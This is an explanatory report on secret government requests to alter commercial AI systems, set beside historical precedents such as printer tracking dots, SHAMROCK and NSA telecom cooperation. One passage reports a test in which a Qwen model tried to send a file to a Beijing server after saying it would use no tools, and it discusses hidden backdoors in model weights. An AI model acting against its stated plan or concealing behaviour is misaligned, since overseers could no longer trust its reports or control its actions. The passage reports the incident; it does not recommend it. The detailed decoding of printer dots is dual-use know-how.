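# Undisclosed government requests to build capabilities into commercial AI systems

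## What counts as an undisclosed request, and which parts of an AI product it could change

Governments sometimes ask technology companies to change products that the public uses. A request is undisclosed when the government, the company or both keep its existence or content from the public at the time. The practice is older than commercial AI. Governments have made such requests, or been seriously suspected of making them, about colour printers, telephone networks, an encryption standard and cloud storage. Since 2025, questions about such requests have also come up for AI systems such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI.

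In October 2025 a federal search warrant to OpenAI became public. As Pfefferkorn (2025) describes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, an undercover agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and described particular prompts and answers. The government used these to obtain a warrant for the account behind them, covering names, addresses, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet. This was a data request, meaning a request for information that a company already holds about its users, and ChatGPT kept working as before for everyone else.

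Suppose the agency had instead asked OpenAI to make ChatGPT silently report anyone who typed something similar. That would have been a capability request, meaning a request to change what a product does. This example is hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that any agency has asked for this. The change would have applied to hundreds of millions of people who weren't suspected of anything, and it could have stayed in the product long after the case closed.

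Government requests for user data at least follow a known process. OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it gives user data to American authorities, except in emergencies. It also publishes how many requests it receives. Pfefferkorn cites 71 for the second half of 2024, OpenAI reported 309 for the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026, including 146 for content such as prompts and files. These counts have no category for capability requests, so a company could receive some without any change in its published figures.

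Data requests and capability requests can overlap. Police can start from a prompt and ask who typed it, which Pfefferkorn calls a "reverse prompt warrant". The 2025 warrant was narrow because it pointed to a single account. A broader one would require the company to search every user's chats, and Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI can do that, and how far back. If it can't, and the government wants it to build the search tool, the data request also becomes a capability request.

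### How much legal force a request carries

At the weak end is the suggestion. An official says what the government would like, and nothing happens to a company that declines. Jawboning is stronger: official pressure by persuasion or threat, without a formal order. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, which this membership body of companies, academics and civil society groups published in October 2025, gives the example of a Missouri attorney general who threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias. No order to change a chatbot went out, but a company's lawyers would read the letter carefully all the same. (American courts have had to decide where persuasion ends and unlawful coercion begins.)

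A government can request a capability by proposing it as a term in a purchase contract. This is a capability request even if the company rejects the term, though the term binds the company only once it has signed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a contract document in which the US Department of Defense sought models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that rarely decline to do what a user asks. OpenAI responded that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement does not contain it.

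A condition of a licence or of release is harder to refuse, because a company that refuses cannot sell its model. The Global Network Initiative notes that China requires developers to obtain a licence before they deploy a model. The American position in 2026 is less clear. In June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to a company post quoted in Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A request that ends in an approval works much like a licence.

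The strongest form of undisclosed request is a secret order under a statute. In the United States, the FBI can demand certain customer records through a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval and usually comes with a gag order that legally bars the recipient from saying it received the letter. A British technical capability notice goes further by requesting a capability rather than data. It requires a communications company to maintain a means of access to data, and the law requires the company to keep the notice secret.

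An informal arrangement is cooperation that no statute or court order requires. It can result from officials' suggestions, from pressure by officials (jawboning), or from a contract the company was free to decline. Whether a request is legally binding is a poor guide to how hard it is to refuse, because a company can challenge an order in court, but it is much less clear what it can do when a government agency that is its largest customer phones with a request.

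### What the secrecy covers

A request can be more or less secret whether or not it is legally binding. The most secret requests are those the public doesn't know exist. The ChatGPT warrant was one of these until a court unsealed it, and Pfefferkorn points out that similar warrants may still be under seal. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI received any national security demands in the second half of 2025, because the company reported the total as "0-249", the range that US law allows it to give.

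In other cases, the public knows about the request but not its contents. When OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, it announced the deal but released only snippets of the text, as The Intercept (2026) reported that March. The government later released a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request federal records, but blacked out every word under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy over undisclosed details of the government's testing of new models.

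The public may also know roughly what the government asked for without knowing which law it relied on. The FBI served a warrant on xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, and got a suspect's prompts. The warrant was still sealed when Stanford CIS (2026) discussed it, so outsiders couldn't tell which legal authority the FBI had relied on. Without knowing the legal basis, an outsider can't judge whether the request was lawful or whether the company could have refused.

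### Where informal influence falls among government interventions

The Global Network Initiative's brief sorts what governments do about AI into five types:

1. "Hard" governance: binding laws, regulations and court rulings.
2. "Soft" governance: non-binding standards, guidelines and principles.
3. Investment: public money, or private money that the government steers.
4. Procurement and usage: the government's purchasing power, and the conditions it sets on public-sector use.
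5. Diffuse and informal interventions: policies that affect AI only indirectly, such as energy policy, together with AI-specific influence that is "more informal and often less-transparent".

Jawboning belongs to the fifth type, along with commercial diplomacy and the "revolving door" between officials' jobs and company jobs. The brief then looks at the five types across three stages of the industry (infrastructure, development and deployment) and finds informal influence at every stage. Chinese officials have pressed local companies to buy local chips. The Biden administration secured voluntary safety commitments from AI developers, and the British government got early access to their models for testing. The last two were public, and the governments presented them as safety measures. The brief warns that governments can also use informal influence, backed by the threat of regulation or withheld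 benefits, to coerce companies into changing their models.

The taxonomy classifies each instrument by type, mostly without regard to whether it is disclosed. Police demands for chatbot logs fall under hard governance, as would a secret statutory order. A redacted contract counts as procurement. Undisclosed requests therefore also fall outside the "informal" category, and a reader who looked only there would miss the ones with the most legal force.

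Under the international standard for restrictions on free expression, a restriction must rest on a law that is publicly accessible and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. According to the brief, governments find this requirement harder to meet with soft or informal measures. A secret instruction to make a chatbot avoid a subject would clearly be hard to justify under this standard, since users couldn't know the rule existed.

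### The parts of an AI product that a request could change

A commercial chatbot is much more than one model, and the simplest way to see its parts is to follow a message through it.

Before passing the message on, the service checks the account against its access rules, which determine who may use which model and for what. Changing these rules gives a capability to some people and withholds it from others, as OpenAI's limited release in June 2026 did.

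Next, the message usually goes through a classifier, a separate program that screens what goes into a model or comes out of it. Adjusting a classifier changes which subjects the product blocks, allows or flags, without changing the model itself. Many services then route the message to one of several models based on its difficulty or topic. A change to the routing can send certain users or questions to a weaker or differently trained model, possibly with no visible sign.

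The chosen model receives the message after a system prompt, which contains written instructions from the developer that users normally don't see. Rewriting the system prompt changes the model's behaviour within minutes, without any training, in every conversation that uses that prompt.

The model's answers come from its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Developers alter them by fine-tuning, a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can change what the model knows, favours or refuses, and it leaves no line of text that someone could later read. The Pentagon's "minimal refusal rates" could in principle come from fine-tuning, looser classifiers or a different system prompt, and the published clause doesn't specify which.

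Before the product returns its output, it may add marks, such as a label in an image file or a faint statistical pattern in the wording. Changing these marks changes what someone who can read them can learn about where a text or picture came from. Some marking is open policy, and the Global Network Initiative lists watermarking rules in the European Union, China and India. A mark that identified individual users without their knowledge would differ from marking done under open policy.

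Finally, the service logs the exchange and keeps the log for some period. Changing what it logs or how long it keeps the log changes what a later data request can obtain. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports the same point from a discussion among companies and outside experts: what a government can get depends on whether the company keeps the data and can link it to a particular user. This matters more for AI agents, which may have access to a user's email, workplace messages, browsing history and login credentials. Pfefferkorn writes that Google received so many warrants for people's whereabouts that it stopped storing Android users' location history. A government could instead ask a company to keep more data, and users would see no difference in the product.

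A hidden change to several of these parts could amount to a backdoor, meaning a way into a system, or a behaviour of it, that its users do not know about. Most capability requests would fall well short of that. For example, if a military customer asks for a model that refuses less often, the change is not a backdoor for that customer, who knows about it.

### Why governments ask quietly and companies agree

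The government's best argument for secrecy is that many methods lose their value once people know about them. A suspect who learns that investigators are after a set of prompts will delete the account, and a foreign intelligence service that knows what a classifier flags will word its questions differently. In the case of the ChatGPT warrant, publicity before the arrest might have warned the person the agents were trying to identify. The argument is strong for keeping operational details secret for a limited time, weaker for hiding a request indefinitely, and weaker still for hiding which law authorises it.

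Companies have their own motives. Some executives and engineers think it is right to help their country's police or armed forces, and they may well agree that the details should stay private. Money is another motive. OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Google, xAI and Anthropic also made agreements. Companies can have influence in these deals too. Contract files obtained by The Intercept (2026) show that the government expected the AI firms to help shape how the military uses their technology.

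Developers may also fear the consequences of refusing. Anthropic wanted contractual bans on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon would not accept them and the talks collapsed. The administration then designated the company a supply-chain risk and moved to ban it from government use. A federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026, but other developers have presumably noticed that it stood for months.

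### Whether anyone has confirmed a government backdoor in an AI model

As of early December 2026, no government, court or company has publicly confirmed a secret government backdoor in a commercial AI model.

The closest recent scare came on 26 October 2026, when the Canadian developer Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, which many companies do to keep their data in-house. During a security test, one of the Chinese company Alibaba's new Qwen3.8 models tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's closed test environment blocked the upload. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported the incident the same day and noted that Cohere is Alibaba's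 rival.

The evidence for espionage looks weak. The file held a short placeholder string. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the dispute, gives the explanation that outside researchers preferred. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated tasks, and if Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Critics added that Cohere's investigation had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred unprompted. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and nobody has produced evidence that a government requested it.

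Still, a capability can exist without anyone having confirmed it. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about an earlier Qwen model that as long as the training data stays closed, nobody can conclusively establish that a model won't add backdoors to the code it writes, even with access to the weights. When a model runs only on the developer's own servers, outsiders don't have the weights either.

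## Tracking dots in colour printers

Colour copiers and laser printers put a hidden tracing code on people's pages for well over a decade before the press wrote about it in 2004. The machine identification code is a pattern of tiny yellow dots that identifies the machine and, on some models, the time of printing. It went unreported for that long even though anyone can look at a printed page under a magnifying glass, which makes a page much easier to examine than an AI model on a developer's servers. A hidden tracing mark in AI outputs could work in much the same way.

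### Who asked for the code

When colour laser printing arrived in the mid-1980s, governments and banks feared an explosion of counterfeiting, according to a Xerox spokesman quoted by Snopes. The spokesman added that in many cases makers had to include the tracing technology to do business internationally. The newspaper columnist Canton (2008) similarly writes in *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* that countries did not want laser printers sold without some way to trace counterfeiters.

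No public document records the first request. The key government papers start in 1995, when the tracing system was already running. That July, Armand (1995), who ran banknote production at the Bank of France, wrote to Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, on behalf of a study group of central banks. The central banks of the G-10, a group of rich countries, had formed the study group in January 1993 with European banknote printers and Australia. The group mainly wanted new copiers to recognise banknotes and refuse to copy them. Armand gave tracing one short paragraph, writing that the Japan Business Machine Makers Association, whose members then made all the world's colour copiers, had "voluntarily developed a tracing system" that let police identify the machine that had produced a forgery.

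It is unclear how voluntary the makers' cooperation was. Armand's committee thought that governments might later need laws to block imports of copiers without adequate anti-counterfeiting systems, and it set up a group of experts to study the legal questions. Such laws would have been a serious threat to Japanese companies selling abroad, although Armand doesn't say whether anyone had made that threat to them. The discussion was also mostly about banknote recognition, because the makers had already provided tracing.

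However, the makers did refuse some requests. The central banks wanted copiers to carry a second detector, which would use microwaves to find special fibres in banknote paper. The Japanese association resisted, and the committee decided to send a delegation to Japan to settle the matter. *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting* (Stone, 1998), a fax sent three years later by the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, reported that the association had rejected the fibres as unsuitable and that a new version was still unproven. So a company could apparently refuse a particular technology, if not the whole project.

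Xerox was more direct about the governments' role, writing in a German product sheet for one of its DocuColor machines that it had fitted the marking system "entsprechend der Forderung zahlreicher Regierungen". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, quoted the sheet in a 2005 records request and translated the phrase as complying with the "standards" of numerous governments. *Forderung* ordinarily means "demand", so the original is stronger than the translation.

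American accounts usually put the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, at the centre. *Printers and Privacy* (Ramasastry, 2005), a law professor's column, followed a magazine report in describing a programme that the government requested and the Secret Service devised. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the agency admitted to a deal with selected makers. The released papers give central banks and the Japanese trade association larger roles, with the Secret Service as one recipient of the results. Both accounts can be true, since Xerox may have made its own arrangement in the 1980s, before the central banks formed their group. Either way, the arrangement was informal. Several governments asked for the capability, the makers agreed under some commercial pressure, and nobody has pointed to a statute that required it.

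### From a forged note to a buyer

The dots are useful to police only if someone can read them and match the machine to a customer. In September 1997 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) wrote to the Secret Service about the decoding software. The Japanese association had developed the software at its own expense and now wanted to charge for it. Each country would pay 500,000 yen for the new version and 200,000 yen for later upgrades. The association budgeted for 22 countries in 1998 and eight more in 1999.

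An investigator scanned the suspect banknote and ran the software from a floppy disk. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, a history based on government documents, the program appears to have identified only the manufacturer. The disk therefore came with a contact for each company, and the manufacturer worked out which machine had printed the note. Stone noted that manufacturers would keep doing this at no extra cost. The last step was to find the buyer through sales records.

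Tracing a printer to its buyer could fail. Canton describes a Dutch investigation into forged train tickets in which two police officers knew the exact printer model and visited a distributor to find out who had bought it. The distributor's records showed only which batch the printer had arrived in, so the officers left with sales information for about 100 printers.

The association attached draft rules for distributing the software, under which only a country's central bank or central police headquarters could apply. The association would confirm the applicant's identity through the study group's secretary or an embassy, and record every disk in a register. A named custodian had to promise to keep the details confidential and to keep copies away from criminals. The stated purpose was to trace counterfeit copies, but the custodian's form contained no promise to use the software only for that.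 The association also declined responsibility for the consequences if a government passed the software on.

### Decoding a DocuColor page

EFF worked out one version of the code in 2005. Its researchers compared the dots on test pages that supporters sent in from Xerox DocuColor machines, and they also printed the same page repeatedly on one printer. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reported that the right-hand part of the pattern stayed the same while other parts changed step by step. The constant part could be the printer's serial number, and the parts that advanced could record the time.

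EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read the dots. The first step is to magnify the page under a blue light, which makes the yellow dots look black. The dots form a grid 15 columns wide and 8 rows high, which the printer repeats over the whole sheet. The top row and leftmost column only serve to catch reading errors. Setting them aside leaves 14 columns with seven positions each.

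Each of these columns is a binary number. From top to bottom, the positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The reader adds up the values of the positions that have dots.

Take an invented page, printed at 14:35 on 9 May 2005 by a machine with the guide's sample serial number, 00654321. The columns that matter would look like this:

| Column | Meaning | Dots at | Number | Extra dot in top row? |
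|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minute | 32, 2, 1 | 35 | No |
| 5 | Hour | 8, 4, 2 | 14 | No |
| 6 | Day | 8, 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 7 | Month | 4, 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 8 | Year | 4, 1 | 5 (2005) | Yes |
| 11 | Serial number, last two digits | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | No |
| 12 | Serial number | 32, 8, 2, 1 | 43 | Yes |
| 13 | Serial number | 64, 1 | 65 | Yes |
| 14 | Serial number, first two digits | None | 00 | Yes |

Reading columns 14 to 11 from right to left gives 00, 65, 43, 21, which is the serial number.

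The extra dots are a parity check. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the printer adds one in the top row whenever the other seven positions hold an even number. The leftmost column does the same for the rows. If a smudge hid the dot representing 8 in the day column, the reader would get day 1 instead of day 9, but that column would have two dots instead of three, and the row of 8s would also have an even count. The error is where that column and row cross. If the damage is worse, the reader can use another copy of the grid on the same sheet.

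Nothing in the grid names a person. It gives a machine and a time, and someone else's records have to supply the rest.

Other manufacturers use other patterns. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018), from the Technical University of Dresden, reports the broadest comparison described here. The researchers analysed 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden (2018), and found four separate formats, according to Sophos News (2018). The Recycler's *German researchers can evade printer security dots* gives the formats' capacities as 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits and calls all four new. They may not all be new, since the DocuColor grid, with 14 columns of seven dots, also holds exactly 98 bits.

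The Dresden group also released a tool that reads the code automatically. It can also make the code meaningless by identifying the format on a page, working out every place where that format could have a dot, and adding extra dots. Part of the study's sample came from a German research centre that had studied the marks in 2005, so the study doesn't show what share of printers on sale today leave a code. Snopes also treats the number of makers and models involved as unknown.

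### How the public found out

In October 2004 the magazine PC World reported on the Dutch ticket investigation, and in November it reported that several companies quietly put serial numbers on colour pages. Peter Crean, a Xerox researcher, explained to the magazine how the dots worked. Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service, said the agency gained information from the marks only in criminal cases.

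In July 2005 EFF (2005) sent the Secret Service a request for records under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). EFF asked when the agency had decided to promote the marks, what inducements it had offered printer makers, whether anyone had used the code outside counterfeiting cases, and why officials had kept it secret. EFF published its decoding that October, before it had received the government's answers.

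EFF says it eventually sent requests to ten federal agencies, and that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released documents in December 2008. The *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* has 25 entries, including the central banks' letter and meeting papers and a two-page distribution list for the tracing system. About half the entries concern a different anti-counterfeiting system, and judging by their descriptions, none is a contract with a printer maker or a record of the original request. A later Secret Service reply named companies that had cooperated, including Canon and Brother, according to *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*, a post by Dave_Minsky on the technology forum Slashdot.

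A small team led by EFF decoded the dots within about a year of the first press reports, using printed pages that anyone could collect. The records of who had agreed to what were in files that the agencies controlled, and they came out years later, with gaps.

### Banknote detection in image software

The other system in the released files, banknote detection, is easy to confuse with tracking dots. It is meant to prevent copying, using software that recognises the image of a banknote and blocks attempts to open or print it. Printers put tracking dots on every page, whatever it contains. The dots help police after a copy is made but don't prevent it.

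By 1998, the central banks' study group had begun working with the American watermarking company Digimarc on detection for personal computers. Its successor, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, gave finished code to the industry for free. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman confirmed in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) that the Fed had approached companies for help, but wouldn't say how many used the code because of confidentiality agreements.

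Adobe's customers discovered anti-counterfeiting code in the new Photoshop CS by accident, when one of them tried to open an image of a $20 bill and complained in an online forum about the program's odd behaviour. Adobe then acknowledged that it had added the code at the request of governments and central bankers, and had kept quiet about it at the bankers' request (Newsday, *Adobe Helped Gov't Fight Counterfeiting*, 2004). Smith (2004), in *HP printers and currency anti-copying measures*, looked through the driver software of a home HP printer and concluded that HP had shipped similar code since at least the summer of 2002.

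The internal emails reveal more than the press statements. On 6 January 2004, Foster (2004), a Federal Reserve official, drafted a statement that all major inkjet suppliers were working "voluntarily" with the central banks and had agreed not to release details. The next day, an Adobe manager sent the Bank of Canada an email with the subject line "Cat's out of the bag", which included a proposed reply to angry customers and asked whether it was acceptable. Foster (2004) circulated the email to colleagues, commenting that a few minor edits would do.

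Experts disagreed about the detection technology. The security specialist Bruce Schneier praised it. Gene Spafford of Purdue University thought Adobe should have told its customers about it prominently, and wondered how closely the company had been able to study code written by outsiders. His second concern applies to any ready-made component that a government gives a company. Detection still intruded less on privacy than tracking dots did. According to the central banks' 2004 statement, it could not track anyone's use of a computer, and a user who triggered it at least saw a warning.

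### Did the dots identify Reality Winner?

In June 2017 The Intercept published a secret National Security Agency report on Russian hacking, and the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a government contractor in Georgia, for leaking it. The Intercept's scan had visible tracking dots, which the blog Errata Security decoded to get a printer serial number, 29535218, and a time, 6:20 on 9 May 2017. Many people concluded that the dots had given Winner away. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) says they "helped to sink" her, while Sophos News calls them one possible clue among many.

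The FBI's account doesn't mention dots. In *Criminal Complaint*, Special Agent Garrick (2017) swore that The Intercept (unnamed in the affidavit) had contacted the agency on 30 May and given it a copy of the report. Staff noticed that the pages seemed folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. Staff searched those six people's desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged email with The Intercept. On 3 June, by Garrick's account, she admitted to printing and mailing the report.

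None of these steps required a tracking code. If the agency had matched the dots to its print records, it would have identified one printer and the minute of printing, and would probably not have needed to compare six people's email. This is some evidence against the popular account that the dots exposed Winner, but it isn't conclusive. Garrick wrote that the affidavit left out part of what he knew, and The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) warned readers that the government's documents contained unproven assertions. EFF said at the time that the dots might have played a part but nobody had published definitive proof. The dots could have identified Winner's printer, but there is no public evidence that they did.

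### Counterfeiting and anonymous publishing

There is a decent case for using the dots against counterfeiting. Nobody compensates a shopkeeper who accepts a forged note, so whoever holds it last bears the loss. Stone reported in 1998 that the tracing system had helped several police forces solve crimes or convict counterfeiters, but gave no numbers. The dots don't spoil a page, and reading them doesn't affect people whose pages never reach an investigator.

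Keeping the code secret is harder to defend. The central bankers worried that criminals might get around a banknote-recognition mark if they knew what it was for, and a forger who knew about tracing could use a stolen printer. But Xerox had mentioned its code in a product sheet and EFF published the key to it in 2005, yet a printer at a US government facility was still printing dots in 2017. Makers would have had little reason to keep the code if public knowledge had made it worthless.

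The dots put people who need to publish anonymously at risk. EFF lawyer Lee Tien pointed to samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet dissidents copied and passed around by hand, and argued that such movements would always need anonymous printed documents. Ramasastry imagined a foreign student in the United States who prints leaflets against their home government. If American officials shared what they could learn from the dots, that government might punish the student on return. She thought the authorities could have told the public about the programme when it began and still pursued counterfeiters.

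The arrangement did not limit how the dots could be used later. Pagano's assurance described the Secret Service's practice, and both EFF and Ramasastry pointed out that no law required the agency to keep to it. The use of the dots did widen in Europe. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, by 2007 Europol, the European police agency, was handling more tracing requests about documents than about forged euros. Many of the document requests may have concerned other forgeries, and the paper gives no example of police tracing a political leaflet.

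European officials seem to have known little about the practice. A Finnish member of the European Parliament asked whether the dots were legal. Frattini (2008), the EU's justice commissioner, replied in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* that he knew of no specific law governing them, and that they might violate the right to privacy if they identified individuals. According to The Register (2008), he stopped short of calling the practice unlawful because the question contained no evidence that anyone was using the dots to identify people. Yet in 2003 the EU's governments had agreed to fund a Europol tracing database that was planned to include personal data about people connected with the traces.

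Private users have since used the code to date printed material too. In 2005 Ramasastry asked whether people in lawsuits might use the dots to establish when someone printed a document. In January 2025 Pokémon collectors used them to date supposed prototype cards from the mid-1990s, and the dots on many of the cards encoded a printing date in 2024.

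## Telephone companies that gave access without a court order

Tracking dots leave a trace on the page, but customers have nothing to examine when a telegraph or telephone company copies their messages for the government, because the messages arrive as usual. American companies gave intelligence agencies this kind of access without a court order for thirty years after the Second World War, and again after September 2001. In both periods, they relied on officials' word that the arrangement was legal or that nobody would prosecute them.

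### Project SHAMROCK, 1945 to 1975

During World War II, the law let military censors read international telegrams. The Army wanted to keep seeing foreign governments' messages in peacetime, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for access. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, part of the final report of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, reconstructs the visit from Army letters. An official at ITT flatly refused. A vice president of Western Union agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled the interception illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president agreed on the same condition as Western Union, and RCA's president was also willing to cooperate once he had heard from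 the Attorney General.

The companies' own lawyers all advised against it. The Communications Act of 1934 barred people who handled telegrams from divulging their contents, and the executives doubted that a civilian court would accept the favourable opinions of the Army's and Navy's lawyers. They also worried that the communications workers' union would find out and report them. The executives were apparently prepared to ignore the legal advice if the Attorney General would protect them. The committee found no record that he promised to do so in 1945, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

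The companies kept asking for protection from prosecution. In December 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that he spoke for President Truman and that they would not be prosecuted, though he warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to get Congress to amend the 1934 law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment, but not unanimously, and left its chairman to decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want the matter debated there. The government therefore gave up its best chance of a legal basis to avoid a public debate. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949. The Church Committee found no later request for them, although the programme ran for another 26 years.

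At first, clerks sorted paper tape and microfilm by hand to pick out the foreign messages. The National Security Agency (NSA) inherited the operation in 1952. When RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape in the early 1960s, the NSA copied the tapes, and by 1964 it could sort the messages electronically. By then it also had a "watch list" of names, which grew to include American antiwar and civil rights activists, and a computer could pull out the telegrams of anyone on it. The companies thought they were helping to collect foreign governments' messages. None asked what the NSA did with the other messages, and the NSA didn't tell them.

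In the last two or three years of the program, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies received no payment or favours, and all of them said they cooperated out of patriotism.

A change in how RCA stored its records had greatly broadened a limited favour without anyone making a new request, and nothing in the original arrangement prevented this. The executives, who had worried a great deal about their own liability, had hardly considered limits on use.

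SHAMROCK became public by luck. Snider, a former committee investigator, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the first clue was a passing reference to a New York office for copying telegrams, in a CIA compilation of its own past abuses. The NSA took weeks to respond and then offered to brief only two senators. It explained the program to the staff only after The New York Times published part of the story. The companies could find no records of any agreement. The most revealing file turned up at the NSA in March 1976, months after the investigation closed.

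The committee also had to decide whether to name the companies. Snider advised against it because exposure would bring lawsuits and might make other companies unwilling to help. The chief counsel replied that the companies owed their customers privacy and deserved to be exposed. An October 1975 White House paper, now in the Ford Library (1975), gives protecting the companies as the main reason for keeping SHAMROCK secret. The senators named them anyway, over President Ford's objection. Customers did sue, but Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, saw companies continue to cooperate, with more lawyers involved and written agreements.

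### Letters to the companies after September 2001

In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which a special court approves electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to conduct some of that surveillance without going to the court. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, each time relying on an assessment of the terrorist threat. Officials involved came to call these assessments the "scary memos". The inspectors general of five agencies later described the programme in their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

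The government has confirmed that the NSA intercepted international communications when it had reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The NSA also collected metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. Declassified appendices from the NSA Office of the Inspector General show that the first authorization was loose enough to be read as permission to intercept conversations with both ends inside the country. Officials changed the wording on 2 November 2001, which ruled out that reading.

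A top-secret working draft leaked in 2013, from the same NSA Office of the Inspector General, describes how the agency recruited companies, which it identifies only by letter. On 8 October 2001 the NSA told its liaison staff to approach Companies A, B and C, and all three agreed within days. The NSA told them that taking part was voluntary. General Michael Hayden, its director, then sent letters stating that the President had authorised the assistance with the Attorney General's legal concurrence. By December 2006 the agency had sent 147 of these letters.

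| Company | Letters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | Agreed in 2001; supplied calls, email and call records |
| B | 44 | Agreed in 2001; supplied calls, email and call records |
| C | 46 | Agreed in 2001; asked in 2003 for a legal opinion and an order to comply |
| D | 11 | Gave a small amount of email in 2003 |
| E | 2 | Chief executive agreed in 2002; general counsel finally declined |
| F | None | Chief executive agreed; company stayed out over liability |
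| G | None | NSA withdrew when the company's lawyer wanted outside advice |

In August 2003 the Attorney General replied to Company C's request with a letter saying that the programme was lawful and directing the company to comply, although the arrangement had been voluntary. The NSA judged that Company G's help was not worth the risk of telling one more lawyer. The NSA kept Company D's letters because nobody at the company had the clearance to store them.

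The legal advice behind the letters was weak. For more than a year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the programme, which the department's inspector general later called "extraordinary and inappropriate". Other lawyers who read Yoo's opinions found that he had omitted a section of FISA on wartime and had not accurately described some of the NSA's activities. In March 2004 the acting Attorney General, James Comey, refused to approve the next renewal. Bush renewed the programme with the White House counsel's signature instead, and changed it only after senior officials, including the head of the FBI, had prepared to resign.

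In its letters to companies that month, the NSA disclosed that a different official had approved the programme, but a company's lawyer could not have learned why from the letters. Companies A and B kept supplying call records until the programme ended.

### The splitter room in San Francisco

The New York Times revealed part of the NSA's surveillance programme in December 2005. The following month, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, went to the office of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). According to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026), he had run a room on the seventh floor of AT&T's Folsom Street building, above a locked room, 641A.

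EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* summarises Klein's account of how a splitter copied customers' internet traffic by dividing the light in a fibre-optic cable between two cables. One copy went on to its destination, and the other went to Room 641A, which EFF says the NSA controlled. J. Scott Marcus, a former technology adviser at the federal telecommunications regulator, reviewed the evidence and judged the equipment well suited to capturing and analysing large volumes of data.

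Klein's evidence is strong on the copying of traffic but weaker on what happened to the copies. A splitter duplicates everything on a fibre, so Boing Boing's phrase about "every byte" passing through is fair for the cables that had one, but this doesn't show that the NSA kept every byte. The NSA's draft partly supports Klein's account. It says three companies gave access to email and internet metadata on links they owned, and that the agency checked links before collecting metadata to ensure that most of the traffic was foreign.

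Installing the splitter changed the network itself, while handing over call records only meant copying files the companies already kept for billing. Customers could not have noticed either one. The public learned of the room because someone who maintained the cables wondered where they went.

### Did Qwest refuse?

Qwest, then the main local telephone company in much of the American West, is the usual example of a company that refused. In May 2006 a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said that in the autumn of 2001 officials had asked for customers' call records. According to the lawyer, Nacchio asked whether they had a warrant or other legal process, and refused when he learned that they didn't want to use any. Nacchio, later convicted of insider trading, also claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. The trial judge excluded the classified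 evidence he wanted to use, so the court never tested that claim.

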